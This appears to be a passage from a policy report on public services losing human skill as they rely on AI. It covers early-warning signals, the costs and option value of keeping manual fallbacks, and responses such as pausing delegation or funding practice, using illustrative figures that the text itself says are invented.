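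Warning signs in one service may not appear in the services that depend on it. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) describes linked systems in which researchers can predict the upstream system's collapse but not the downstream system's. A power grid might therefore show warning signs while the hospitals it supplies show none.

False alarms are a problem too. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signals although no abrupt change follows. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but also means missing more real cases. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, a low threshold gave warnings up to 16 days ahead, but more than half were false positives. Doubling the threshold cut the false-positive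 rate to about 10% but caught at most 65% of the real cases.

Suppose a country monitored 100 services with that stricter threshold, and five of them were close to collapse. It would expect about three correct alarms and nine or ten false ones, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct. An alarm might justify a closer look at a service, but not the cost of retraining its whole staff.

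The method detects only gradual loss of stability, so a sudden retirement of trainers or a government order would give no such signal. Measuring restoration time directly is slower and more expensive, but the result means the same thing whether or not a tipping point exists. Services can still record how quickly staff regain their usual speed after each outage, since slow recovery is a problem in itself.

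### Is a fallback worth keeping?

Keeping a manual fallback reduces output. If each of the benefits office's 20 caseworkers spent one day in ten deciding claims by hand, the office would handle about 50 fewer claims a day, one caseworker's normal output. Across a whole economy, the lost output would be large, and most functions would never need the fallback.

Manual work may also be less safe. Suppose pharmacists let through one dangerous prescription per 1,000 with AI and five without it. If a hospital group used 10,000 real prescriptions a year for unaided practice, about 40 more dangerous prescriptions would reach patients each year. The group could avoid this harm with simulated or shadow exercises but would still have to pay for the pharmacists' time.

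Some functions never had a manual version. No team of people could check every card payment for fraud in the fraction of a second before a shop accepts it. The fallback for such functions has to be a simpler service, such as fixed rules and a low limit on each payment. Even where people can do the work, managers given a target for drills or trained staff may meet it without keeping the ability to work manually.

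These objections are good reasons not to demand a fallback everywhere, but they are weaker against keeping one for a few functions people cannot live without. During a long loss of AI, the alternative to a slow manual service may be no service at all, so a fallback can be worth having even if it performs worse than the AI.

The best argument for keeping a fallback is its option value, the benefit of being able to decide later with better information. Suppose the fallback costs £4 million a year, and within three years the government will know whether it must withdraw the AI. If it must, the fallback would prevent £150 million of harm. Keeping the fallback for three years costs £12 million, so it pays if the chance of withdrawal is above 8%. The government can drop the fallback at any time, but once the staff have gone it may be unable to get them back.

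Nobody knows the true probability, and someone who thinks it is 1% will reasonably reject the expense. But an organisation deciding for itself may ignore harm to others, as it may with a staffing reserve. In Battu's model, users gain from today's productivity but give too little weight to how valuable human skill will be to everyone else. The model also allows for AI that builds skill, for instance by asking people for their own diagnosis before giving an answer. Such a design could preserve some capacity at a lower cost than days without AI.

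A government can also accept a lower minimum service level. The benefits office's qualified caseworkers can decide 325 claims a day, short of the minimum of 400. If the office gave 100 urgent claimants a day a flat emergency payment without a full decision, the minimum would fall to 300 and residual human capacity would rise from 0.81 to 1.08. Some people would receive the wrong amount, but nobody would go without money. Somebody outside the office should approve such a change, because lowering the minimum is an easy way to hide a decline in capacity.

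### What to do when a threshold is crossed

The laboratories reach their action threshold after two quarters, when restoration time is 8 weeks. The government could then pause further delegation, pay for practice, or do both. In the table, a pause halves the growth in restoration time but does not stop it, because existing staff still retire and forget. Practice has no effect for two quarters and then shortens restoration time by 4 weeks a quarter, before adding the continued growth. All the figures are invented.

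| Response after two quarters | Restoration time after four quarters | After six quarters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Pause further delegation | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Fund practice | 12 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Both | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |

Combining a pause with practice preserves a margin throughout. A pause alone delays the loss by two quarters, while practice alone eventually works but leaves no margin until then. A pause is quick to announce but hard to define, because a supplier can expand what an AI system does through an ordinary update. The rule would have to cover the tasks that staff stop doing as well as new purchases.

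Funding has to pay for enough practice to keep people capable. In *The enrichment paradox*, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raises their final capability from 0.16 to 0.31 when K is 0.90. The paper correctly describes this as preserving 92% more capability, but 0.31 is still well below the 0.5 that it treats as resilient. People pass that level only when they do 40% of tasks themselves. The exact figures depend on the same uncertain rates, but they show why a service should test whether its practice is enough. The paper also recommends keeping training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships, which would speed up relearning if the skill were nearly lost.

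The government should decide in advance who can order a response and what would end it. Perez finds that none of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed fully specifies what must be preserved when an AI system stops, or when the system may resume. For the laboratories, the rule might end the pause after two successive exercises, run by outside inspectors, show a restoration time below 6 weeks.

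For some functions, keeping the ability to return to manual operation will cost too much, and the government may do better to accept irreversibility openly. It would then have to protect the function in other ways, for example by keeping a tested model on its own computers and a second one from an unrelated developer. It should also demand stronger evidence that the AI is safe before the last manual capacity is lost, because there would be no good way to respond to a fault discovered afterwards. Legislators should approve the decision, and regulators need to know about it so that no safety plan for that function relies on switching the AI off.
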